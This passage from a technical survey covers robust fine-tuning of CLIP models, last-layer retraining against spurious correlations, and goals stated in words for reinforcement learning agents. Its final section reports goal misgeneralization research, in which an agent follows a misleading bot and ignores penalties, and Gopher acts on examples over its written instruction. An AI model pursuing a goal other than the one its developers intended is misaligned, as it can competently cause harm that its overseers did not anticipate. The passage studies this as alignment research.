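Both ID and OOD accuracy kept rising while effective robustness fell, because OOD accuracy rose by less than the ID gains would predict. A developer who wants the most correct answers might therefore still prefer the final model to the one with the highest effective robustness.

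These models had learned from images with class labels, so the peak did not require language. Another model, pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, was tested without any ImageNet training; its classes were matched to ImageNet's instead. It had about as much effective robustness as the best zero-shot CLIP model, though its ImageNet accuracy was lower.

Preserving a model's performance on its pretraining task is apparently not enough to prevent the decline. To test whether forgetting causes it, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 while continuing to show it ImageNet pictures. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without those pictures, but it kept no more effective robustness. They also tried keeping the old class list and changing the order of easy and hard examples, and neither helped.

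At its peak, the study's most accurate robust model correctly classified about 10% of the ImageNet pictures that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong. A partly fine-tuned model therefore differs from ordinary models in which pictures it gets wrong, not only in how many.

### Measuring how far the embeddings drift

Morelli and colleagues measured the change directly in a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models through the similarities each one finds between pictures. For each model, subtract the average embedding from all the embeddings and take the dot product of every pair. Call the results Kᵢⱼ for the original model and Lᵢⱼ for the fine-tuned one. Then

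CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of pictures. This is the cosine between two long lists of similarities. It equals 1 if both models arrange the pictures in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

Morelli and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the original embeddings. It is the same kind of tool that revealed the red tint in the melanoma classifier, and it describes each picture with 16 active features out of 2,048. Feature overlap is the average share of active features that a picture keeps after fine-tuning. WiSE-FT, L2 and SAE-FT in the table are methods for limiting the drift.

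| Model | CKA with zero-shot | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 43% |
| L2 penalty | 1.00 | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 78% |

After plain fine-tuning, a typical picture keeps about 3 of its 16 features. Morelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erases about 80% of the concepts, but the overlap alone can't establish this. The autoencoder can detect concepts only along their original directions, so it would also miss concepts that fine-tuning had moved to new ones. It also reconstructed the fine-tuned embeddings worse than guessing their average would, so the features it finds in them are unreliable. CKA is better evidence because rotating the embeddings doesn't affect it, and a value of 0.40 still indicates a large change.

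Measurements of weight drift also support this. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between fine-tuned and original weights, divided by the size of the original weights. It was 0.38 for plain fine-tuning and 0.08 for WiSE-FT. Across the methods compared, those with more drift tended to have lower zero-shot accuracy afterwards (a correlation of −0.82). This does not show that distance alone causes the damage, because several of the methods with the most drift also trained on deliberately altered pictures.

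### Averaging the weights

WiSE-FT is the simplest way to undo some of the drift. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and then average every weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ holds the weights of the zero-shot model, including its text head, and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned model. Setting α to 0 gives the zero-shot classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than either.

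If only the head has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the class scores. In the earlier two-feature case, the text head scored pictures by 2c + b and the head trained on biased labels by 2c + 2.94b, so averaging them with α = 0.5 gives 2c + 1.97b. The averaged head gets 95% right on data like the training set, compared with 92% for the text head and 96% for the trained head. On pictures with misleading backgrounds, it gets 51% right, compared with 69% for the text head and 32% for the trained head. Averaging therefore keeps most of the gain on familiar data and avoids about half of the loss on misleading pictures, but it is still a compromise because both heads rely on the background.

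An average of two classifiers can be more accurate than either one when they make different errors. Wortsman and colleagues found that when the text head and a trained head disagreed on ImageNet pictures, the trained head was more confident and more often determined the average's answer, while the text head did so on most of the shifted sets. The average therefore tends to follow whichever classifier does better on that kind of picture, without a separate step to detect the shift.

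Averaging all the layers is riskier, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. If two networks are trained from different random weights, averaging their weights usually gives a network that performs at chance. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high for weighted averages of the two. Wortsman and colleagues observe this but do not have a full explanation.

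With a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14 at high resolution, the zero-shot classifier got 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% over the five shifted sets. Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy to 86.2% but lowered the average on the shifted sets to 68.6%. Averaging the two models' weights with α = 0.5 gave 86.8% and 76.9%, higher than either model on both measures.

The method does not require a head defined by text. Wortsman and colleagues also applied it to a model pretrained on JFT labels, whose ImageNet head they built by matching classes by hand. With α = 0.8, OOD accuracy was 2.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model's, and ImageNet accuracy was within 0.2 points. Singh and colleagues used a linear probe as the starting model for encoders that had no text head. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late versions of a language model fine-tuned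 on reasoning problems, to combine the early version's varied answers with the late version's accuracy.

WiSE-FT does not protect against every kind of change. When Chopra and colleagues altered pictures by tiny amounts calculated to cause errors, the averaged model classified 0% of them correctly.

### Fine-tuning with sentences

Plain fine-tuning uses the text encoder to set the head's initial weights, then discards it. FLYP, the method of Goyal and colleagues, instead continues training both encoders with the contrastive loss from pretraining. It pairs each labeled picture with a caption made from its class name, such as "a photo of a dog". Afterwards, the model classifies pictures by comparing them with class sentences, as a zero-shot classifier does.

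This loss has an odd side effect. If a batch contains two dogs, each picture has to match its own caption and not the other's, although both captions describe it equally well. Goyal and colleagues removed these false mismatches on PatchCamelyon, where the two classes make them very common, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. They tested three other possible reasons for FLYP's success:

- They used the class sentences as the head and updated both encoders, but with cross-entropy instead of the contrastive loss. On iWildCam, the score fell by 2 points ID and 0.6 OOD, and results on ImageNet were also much worse.
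- They kept the contrastive loss but froze the text encoder. On iWildCam, this cost 2.5 points ID and 1.3 OOD.
- They used one sentence template on ImageNet instead of 80, which made no difference.

Goyal and colleagues infer that fine-tuning exactly as in pretraining helps, but they do not know why. FLYP's OOD advantage is smaller than a comparison with plain fine-tuning suggests. On ImageNet, FLYP got 82.6% ID and 60.2% OOD. LP-FT, which uses the sentences only at the start, scored 0.3 points higher OOD. FLYP did better OOD only after weight averaging, with 63.2% to LP-FT's 61.8%.

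Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with FLYP also made it worse at classifying Waterbirds pictures with misleading backgrounds. *StarFT* reports that worst-group accuracy fell from 25.9% to 21.5%.

The StarFT method adds a penalty to FLYP. A language model first lists features that might mislead an image classifier, such as backgrounds, and gives examples of each. During training, every picture gets an additional caption that includes one of them, such as "a photo of a husky on the beach". For picture i, let q̃ᵢ be the original model's probabilities over the additional captions of other classes in the batch, and qᵢ the fine-tuned model's. The loss is

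contrastive loss + λ · average of KL(q̃ᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ. The fine-tuned model can learn to recognize a husky better, but it pays a price if its responses to these cue-laden captions change. Captions of the picture's own class are left out, since preserving the original model's answer there would interfere with learning the class.

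After StarFT training on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 40.2% and average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.1%, although the model had seen no Waterbirds pictures. The penalty only keeps the model's use of the background close to what it was before this training, so it can't by itself explain the improvement. Perhaps the model learned more about birds from ImageNet, which has many bird classes, while the penalty kept it from learning more about scenery.

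On the ImageNet variants, naming the cues matters less. FLYP averaged 60.6% accuracy over four of them in this study. Adding the penalty with random words in the captions raised this to 63.8%, and replacing the random words with named cues raised it to 64.2%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the penalty holding the model close to its original behavior, whatever words the extra captions contain.

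### Penalizing the drift itself

If staying close to the original model is what helps, a penalty could enforce this without captions. Let r⁰ be a picture's embedding under the original image encoder and r its embedding under the fine-tuned one. Morelli and colleagues tested an L2 penalty, which adds the squared distance to the usual loss:

cross-entropy + λ‖r − r⁰‖².

This differs from penalizing changes in the weights, because many weight changes hardly affect the embeddings, while some small ones affect them a lot. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, a penalty on weight changes raised OOD accuracy on ImageNet only from 54.8% to 57.9%.

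SAE-FT, the method that Morelli and colleagues propose, is more selective. It uses the sparse autoencoder that they trained on the original embeddings. Let s⁰ and s be the feature activations before and after fine-tuning, and let W turn feature activations back into an embedding. SAE-FT adds a weighted sum of two penalties to cross-entropy:

‖(r − r⁰) − W(s − s⁰)‖² and (1/p) Σ |sₖ|, summed over the features k that were inactive in s⁰,

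where p is the number of features. One penalty discourages changes that the known features can't express, and the other discourages switching on new features. The model remains free to change the strength of the features a picture already has. For example, zero-shot CLIP classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature was stronger, and the answer was correct.

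The table compares the methods with CLIP ViT-B/16. OOD accuracy is the mean over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Mean OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

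Training on labels while preserving the pretrained features gives higher ID and OOD accuracy than the zero-shot classifier. With the L2 penalty, the gain is 14.5 points ID and 5.0 points OOD. The tradeoff between a text head's good OOD accuracy and a learned head's good ID accuracy therefore comes partly from training that fails to preserve those features.

More than half of the OOD gain comes from ImageNet-V2, whose pictures closely resemble those in the training set. On the other three sets, zero-shot CLIP averages 58.7% and the L2 model 61.4%. The gain is also smaller with SigLIP 2, a newer model. SAE-FT raised its ImageNet accuracy from 78.5% to 85.3% but its mean OOD accuracy only from 71.8% to 73.0%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 and fell slightly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. As zero-shot classifiers improve, training on labeled ordinary photos seems to add less accuracy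 on very different kinds of pictures.

A simple L2 penalty on drift improves mean OOD accuracy over plain fine-tuning by 5.4 points, nearly as much as SAE-FT's 5.5. The difference is about as large as the variation between SAE-FT training runs. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy advantage is marginal and emphasize interpretability instead. SAE-FT is also easier to get wrong. With 32 active features per picture instead of 16, and no other change, its mean OOD accuracy fell to 60.7%, but ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, a drop that a developer could easily have missed.

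Limiting drift also preserves the ability to define new classes in words. Morelli and colleagues paired text heads for four other datasets with image encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet. Average accuracy was 86.7% for the original CLIP, 83.1% after plain fine-tuning, and 87.8% with either the L2 penalty or SAE-FT.

High accuracy on the ImageNet variants does not guarantee robustness to a spurious cue. CaRot, another robust fine-tuning method, trains a model to match the outputs of a copy whose weights are a slowly updated average of its own, starting from the zero-shot model. CaRot averaged 63.7% on the four variants, but *StarFT* reports that its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 27.1%, barely above zero-shot CLIP's 25.9%. Morelli and colleagues did not test the L2 penalty or SAE-FT on Waterbirds.

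### Smaller gains on WILDS

These methods preserve the zero-shot model's strengths, but it has few on iWildCam and FMoW. The table gives the results that Morelli and colleagues list for ViT-B/16. The iWildCam scores are macro F1. The FMoW scores are accuracy, measured over all regions for ID and in the worst region for OOD.

| Method | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
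| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6% | 40.2% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2% | 42.1% |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 68.6% | 40.1% |
| StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 | 68.4% | 41.0% |
| CaRot | 40.6 | 29.2 | 51.9% | 26.8% |
| L2 penalty | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2% | 42.8% |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2% | 42.8% |

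The best OOD results on iWildCam and FMoW are about 2.5 points above plain fine-tuning, less than half the gain on ImageNet. On iWildCam, SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 points between training runs, so even its lead there is uncertain. The L2 penalty did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on iWildCam. CaRot did worst of all the trained models on FMoW. *StarFT* attributes its poor results to the weak zero-shot model it learns from.

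The L2 penalty still helped on FMoW, though the zero-shot classifier is poor there. The penalty probably helped because it preserves only the image embeddings, which are more useful on FMoW than the class names. WiSE-FT also averages in the text head, and with α = 0.5 this poor head has a large influence.

Wortsman and colleagues got better results from WiSE-FT with their larger CLIP model. With α = 0.5, OOD scores rose by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam compared with plain fine-tuning, while ID scores fell by at most 0.3. The larger encoder may explain part of the difference, and the fine-tuned models may also have differed. In the table, WiSE-FT with the best α does worse on iWildCam than plain fine-tuning. That should be impossible if both rows used the same fine-tuned model, since α = 1 would return that model. Morelli and colleagues took the plain fine-tuning scores from the StarFT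 paper, so the WiSE-FT rows probably started from a weaker model.

### Choosing α without OOD data

Developers usually have no labeled images from the shifted data their classifier will be used on, and ID accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with two learning rates, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on the shifted sets. Weight averaging reduces this risk, because even a model trained with the harmful learning rate did well after averaging. Developers still have to choose one number, α, but they can try different values without retraining.

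Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, and Singh and colleagues adopted this as their default. For the large CLIP model, the best α would have raised mean OOD accuracy on the ImageNet variants only 0.5 points above the accuracy at α = 0.5.

Goyal and colleagues instead chose the α with the highest accuracy on ID validation pictures. This gives the fine-tuned model too much weight, because what it learned from the labels raises its accuracy on those pictures. For ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy is highest with α around 0.7, while mean OOD accuracy over the five shifted sets is highest at 0.4. Goyal and colleagues got 82.5% ID and 61.3% OOD accuracy this way, whereas α = 0.5 gives 81.7% and 63.0% with the same encoder. On iWildCam, their averaged model scored the same as the plain fine-tuned model, so they apparently selected α = 1, which leaves the fine-tuned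 model unchanged.

ID validation is still useful for detecting a poor zero-shot model. On ImageNet, ID accuracy at α = 0.5 is about a point lower than at the best α. In the WILDS results of Morelli and colleagues, the gap was 6.2 points on iWildCam and 7.7 on FMoW, and OOD scores were lower too. A developer can therefore start with α = 0.5 and move toward the fine-tuned model only if ID accuracy drops by several points.

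## Retraining only the last layer or a small adapter

Robust fine-tuning limits how much training on labels can change the encoder, but it doesn't change the labels. If 95% of the labeled waterbirds are on water, training still rewards even a model that stays close to CLIP for using the water as a cue. Developers can instead change which labeled pictures the head learns from. If that makes the head robust, the problem is biased labels rather than learning from labels in general.

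### Birds on a gray background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first asked whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognize the bird. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same birds on a plain gray background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

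| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Gray background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land, and it misclassified most of its worst group. With the backgrounds removed, it did almost as well as a network trained on the birds alone. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's class score was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The embedding therefore contained the core feature, but the head gave it too little weight relative to the background.

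### Deep feature reweighting

If only the weights are wrong, replacing the head should be enough. The method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the labeled pictures, without group labels.
2. Freeze the encoder, discard the head, and compute embeddings for a held-out set with known groups.
3. Keep every picture from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
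4. Fit a new linear head by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten heads.

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are a spurious cue for toxicity.

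| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training set, so the 4-point losses on the two image datasets occur on data where the cue still works. Each Waterbirds head was trained on about 500 balanced images. Holstege and colleagues report 182 blond men in the CelebA validation set, so each balanced CelebA sample would hold 728 images, 182 from each of the four groups. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group. It reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it requires group labels for the entire training set, which has 162,770 images in CelebA.

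In the two-feature case, a head trained on balanced groups ignores the background and gets about 84% in every group. It can do this because the encoder supplies the two features separately. If the encoder supplied only the mixture c + 0.5b, no linear head could use the bird without also using the background. Accuracy on misleading pictures would then be Φ(0.5), or 69%, however well balanced the labels were.

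To find out where the useful features come from, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the rare groups entirely from the network's training data, then fitted the new head to balanced training pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, so the encoder had learned the core feature without counterexamples. Learning it still required enough data. Without ImageNet pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, but 85.0% on the larger CelebA.

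They also applied DFR to an ImageNet encoder that had never trained on either dataset, which amounts to fitting a linear probe on balanced labels. It got 88.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds, higher than even the 83.6% that Rubinstein and colleagues got from a text head with species names. On CelebA it got 73.1%, about the same as the 74.0% that Zhang and Ré report for a CLIP text head. The encoders differ, so the comparison is rough, but a head learned from a few hundred suitable labels can match or beat one defined in words.

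### Contrastive adapters

DFR requires a set of pictures with known groups. Zhang and Ré avoid this requirement during training by using the text head's mistakes instead. If CLIP misclassifies one waterbird as a landbird but classifies another correctly, the two embeddings are probably far apart, perhaps because the backgrounds differ.

Their contrastive adapter, a small network on frozen embeddings, learns to bring such pictures together. Each training step picks an "anchor", a picture that the text head misclassifies. It also picks P "positives", pictures of the same class that the text head gets right, and several "negatives", the anchor's nearest neighbors from other classes. If z(u) is the adapter's normalized output for picture u, the loss for an anchor u is

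−(1/P) Σₚ log [ exp(z(u)·z(p)/τ) / (exp(z(u)·z(p)/τ) + Σₘ exp(z(u)·z(m)/τ)) ]

where p runs over the positives and m over the negatives. This resembles CLIP's pretraining loss, with other pictures in place of the captions. A gull in a forest must become more similar to gulls at sea than to the forest birds it currently resembles.

Training also includes the usual cross-entropy loss against the class descriptions, and it shows the text head's mistakes as often as its successes.

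The contrastive adapter raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot on nine benchmarks. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, it reached 86.9%, compared with 65.9% for the ordinary probe and 25.7% for the text head. Even with 100 training pictures, only one from the smallest group, it beat zero-shot by 20.8 points on Waterbirds.

The largest of the nine gains was on Living-17, from 6.0% to 62.0%, but an ordinary adapter reached 70.7%. Ordinary training was also better on CIFAR-10.02, at 68.8% compared with 60.7%. Neither dataset has a strong spurious cue, so pulling the examples the text head misclassifies toward those it classifies correctly seems to help mainly when such a cue has separated the two groups.

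Zhang and Ré also tried DFR with the same hint, balancing examples the text head got wrong against those it got right instead of balancing the true groups. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, this reached 89.6% accuracy on the worst group, close to the contrastive adapter's 90.0%. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, it did no better than an ordinary probe, so a text head's mistakes are an unreliable substitute for group labels.

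### Balanced data or a second round of training?

Earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training set. If so, some of the benefit would come from the retraining itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

The first hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which the embeddings of a class's training pictures shrink toward their average as training continues. The common groups would dominate that average and bias the head. The embeddings of held-out pictures do not collapse like this, so a head fitted to them might be fairer, especially if gradient descent led it to the max-margin solution.

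The measurements did not support this idea. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the spread within classes stayed well above zero even after more than three times the usual training. The retrained heads were still some distance from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training set and the held-out set used for retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. The ordinary networks used for comparison also trained on the held-out examples, so they had no less data. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. The average correlation between the worst-group accuracies of retrained and ordinary networks was 0.93 on Waterbirds,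 almost 1 on CivilComments, and about 0.75 on CelebA.

The earlier gains on Waterbirds arose because the held-out pictures came from the benchmark's validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Other methods balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), for example, weights each held-out picture in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the original network's probability for the correct class. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. The network makes more of its mistakes on rare groups, so they gain influence without anyone labeling the groups.

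Balancing only the classes helps less than balancing the groups, as the CelebA counts in Holstege and colleagues show. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in the training set and 48% of the others, so knowing that a person is a man lowers the odds of "blond" by a factor of 8.4. Giving both classes equal weight raises the odds of "blond" 5.7-fold for everyone. This moves the boundary in favor of blond men, but a head that follows the odds still gives "blond" lower odds when the person is a man. Balancing the groups also removes this effect of sex on the odds.

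Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR probably sets an upper limit for retraining methods that lack group labels. But exactly equal groups are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI dropped somewhat as the ratio of group sizes approached 1.

### Weighting rare examples

DFR balances its data by discarding most of the common pictures. A developer could instead keep them all and multiply the loss on the rare ones. The usual multiplier is the ratio of the two class sizes, π₋/π₊, where π₊ is the rare class's share. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too small when the head has many weights and few examples. Their theorem covers rare classes, not groups with a spurious cue, and it assumes normally distributed embeddings and squared-error loss. If δ is the number of embedding entries divided by the number of examples, the multiplier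 that equalizes the two classes' errors is

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ).

If 20% of the examples are rare and δ is 0.2, the usual multiplier is 4, but the formula gives 4 + 3 = 7. The multiplier has to be larger because a flexible head fits heavily weighted examples more closely, which shrinks their errors and so their influence. In the equations behind the theorem, an example with weight ω influences the head in proportion to ω/(1 + κω), where κ is 1/7 here. A rare example with weight 7 therefore has an influence of 3.5 and a common one with weight 1 has 0.875, which gives the intended ratio of 4 to 1. Once δ reaches 2π₊, no multiplier is large enough to achieve the intended ratio.

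Their formulas can also be used to calculate how much discarding data increases the error. In the same example, with class averages two standard deviations from the midpoint, weighting gives an error of 5.5% on each class, compared with 9.1% for discarding.

To test the theory, Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that recognizes straight hair in CelebA portraits, where 21% of the pictures belong to that class. They counted only the three directions that hold 99% of the embeddings' variance, because most of the others are irrelevant. With 20 examples, the formula gives a multiplier of 5.3 instead of 3.8. The larger multiplier gave a much lower error on the worse class, though it was not exactly the best value. With 1,000 examples, the two multipliers are nearly equal, and neither was the best.

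The evidence on discarding data is mixed. Hill and colleagues found that DFR on CelebA consistently did better when they discarded common pictures than when they reweighted or repeated rare ones. Also on CelebA, but with groups predicted by a ResNet-50 text head, Zhang and Ré got 89.6% by repeating rare pictures and 76.9% by discarding common ones.

### Whitening a small balanced set

Balanced labels do not fully determine a head either. With 500 pictures and 2,048 entries in each embedding, many heads can fit every label, so ordinary fitting can still favor high-variance features. Whitening removes that preference.

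DFR already rescales each entry to unit variance, but this leaves the entries correlated. For example, if 100 rescaled entries each have a correlation of 0.5 with all the others, one direction has a variance of 50.5 and every other direction has a variance of 0.5. For an ordinary probe on Waterbirds, whitening, which also removes the correlations, beat this kind of rescaling by 23.6 points on the worst group.

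Whitening also raised the worst-group accuracy of DFR and AFR on Waterbirds, but it made no significant difference to either on CelebA or MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues note that the methods already relied less on high-variance directions on those two datasets. The amount of balanced data may be one reason. Their version of the Waterbirds validation set keeps the spurious correlation and contains only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample has 52 pictures, compared with 728 portraits for CelebA and 3,678 sentence pairs for MultiNLI.

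The method assumes that the spurious cue is among the features that vary most. It also requires a good estimate of the variances. When there are about as many noise entries as examples, plain whitening magnifies directions that contain only noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before using them.

### Features that mix the cue with the class

A new head can only reweight the features the encoder supplies. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Colored patches are attached to the skin in nearly half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones. They pasted patches onto malignant pictures to create the missing group, then retrained the head of a ResNet-50 on a validation set of 240 pictures, 60 from each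 group.

| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose by 21 points, but they measure this on the group that was worst before retraining. The lowest accuracy in any group rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%. The new head misses far fewer cancers but raises more false alarms, flagging 22% of benign lesions without a patch as cancer.

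They also mapped which parts of an image activated individual entries of the embedding. Some entries responded mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas, and DFR gave them zero weight. Others responded only to the lesion. But some responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one, and DFR kept some of these. A linear head can't separate the two responses, much as it can't separate c from b in the mixture c + 0.5b.

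The maps cover only a few examples, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate. The new head recognized malignant lesions more often with a patch than without one, so the group accuracies do not show that patches still push the answer toward "benign". But that result is also hard to interpret, because the patches on malignant pictures were all pasted, and the head may have learned to recognize the pasting.

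Kirichenko and colleagues found clearer limits to retraining only the last layer. In one experiment, they joined a handwritten digit to a small photo of a car or truck, and the digit perfectly predicted the label during training. A new head could not reliably identify the vehicle from the embedding. In another, they tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture by retraining its head on pictures with altered textures. This raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

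### Who has to know the cue

Most of these methods require someone to know the cue in advance. A DFR head for CelebA learns from 728 portraits at a time, but finding the 182 blond men requires checking the gender of all 3,056 blond people in the validation set. Contrastive adapters use no group labels in training, but Zhang and Ré used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings, as Holstege and colleagues did for AFR. Whitening and class balancing need no group labels, but they fix less of the problem.

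A group-balanced set also protects only against the cue that defines its groups. Balancing skin pictures by colored patches would leave a red tint as predictive as before. Removing a cue by naming it has the same limitation, though writing a phrase takes much less work than gathering several hundred labeled pictures. Sometimes the pictures needed for balancing do not exist. The ISIC photographs included no malignant lesion with a patch, so Le and colleagues had to make some before balancing the groups.

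## Goals stated in words for language models and reinforcement learning

Biased examples can also mislead a system that acts. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) receives numerical rewards for its actions, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. These rewards take the place of labels and can likewise be consistent with more than one rule. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, therefore want to know whether a goal stated in words generalizes better than one learned from examples.

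### An agent that follows the wrong leader

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study systems that learn the wrong goal despite getting correct feedback throughout training. The term applies only when a system in a new situation keeps the skills it would need for the intended goal but its behavior fits a different goal, so a system that merely breaks down doesn't count.

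In one example, an agent moves through a simulated world of colored spheres and has to visit them in an order it doesn't know. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a second bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. At test time, the experimenters replace this bot with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent follows it anyway and does far worse than an agent moving at random, although it can observe the penalties it receives.

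Visiting the spheres in the right order and following the other bot both earned high rewards in training, much as "waterbird" and "water" both fit most of the Waterbirds labels. Shah and colleagues worry about such cases because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. They designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

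A sentence could easily distinguish the two goals, but it could help only if the agent itself read it and had learned elsewhere what it meant. If the developer used the sentence to compute the reward, nothing would change, because the reward already matched the intended goal in every situation, including the test. The agent went wrong because its training never required it to ignore a misleading bot.

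Another example from the paper shows that even this may not be enough. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a written instruction and ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each sample contained exactly two unknowns, so the model always had to ask the user for their values first. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked "What's 6?" when it had to evaluate 6 + 2.

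The instruction was to give the answer "when the values of all variables are known", which should have ruled out this question. The examples fit both the intended rule and the rule "always ask at least one question", and they influenced the model more than the instruction did. Labeled pictures can similarly have more influence than a class name when a developer combines the two. Gopher is older than today's chat models, which developers train to follow written instructions, so a current model would probably not make this particular mistake.

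More varied training can also lead an agent to learn the goal the developer meant. In a game with apples, monsters and shields, an agent trained only on the first 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100 steps switched to apples. The developer has to anticipate which situations are missing from training, as with adding waterbirds on land to the training set.

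### One sentence as a reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to turn a sentence directly into a reward. A simulator draws a picture of each state s that the agent reaches. If v(s) is the normalized embedding of this picture and t that of a sentence describing the task, the reward is

R(s) = t·v(s).

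The reward is the class score of a zero-shot classifier with only one class. The experimenters used it to train a simulated humanoid robot on goals stated in sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They did not have to write a reward function by hand or label any training examples.

A single score has no second class to compare it with, so the reward also depends on features of the picture that have nothing to do with the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tried adding a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", with normalized embedding b. Let p be the point closest to v(s) on the line through b and t. The new reward is

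1 − ½‖αp + (1 − α)v(s) − t‖²,

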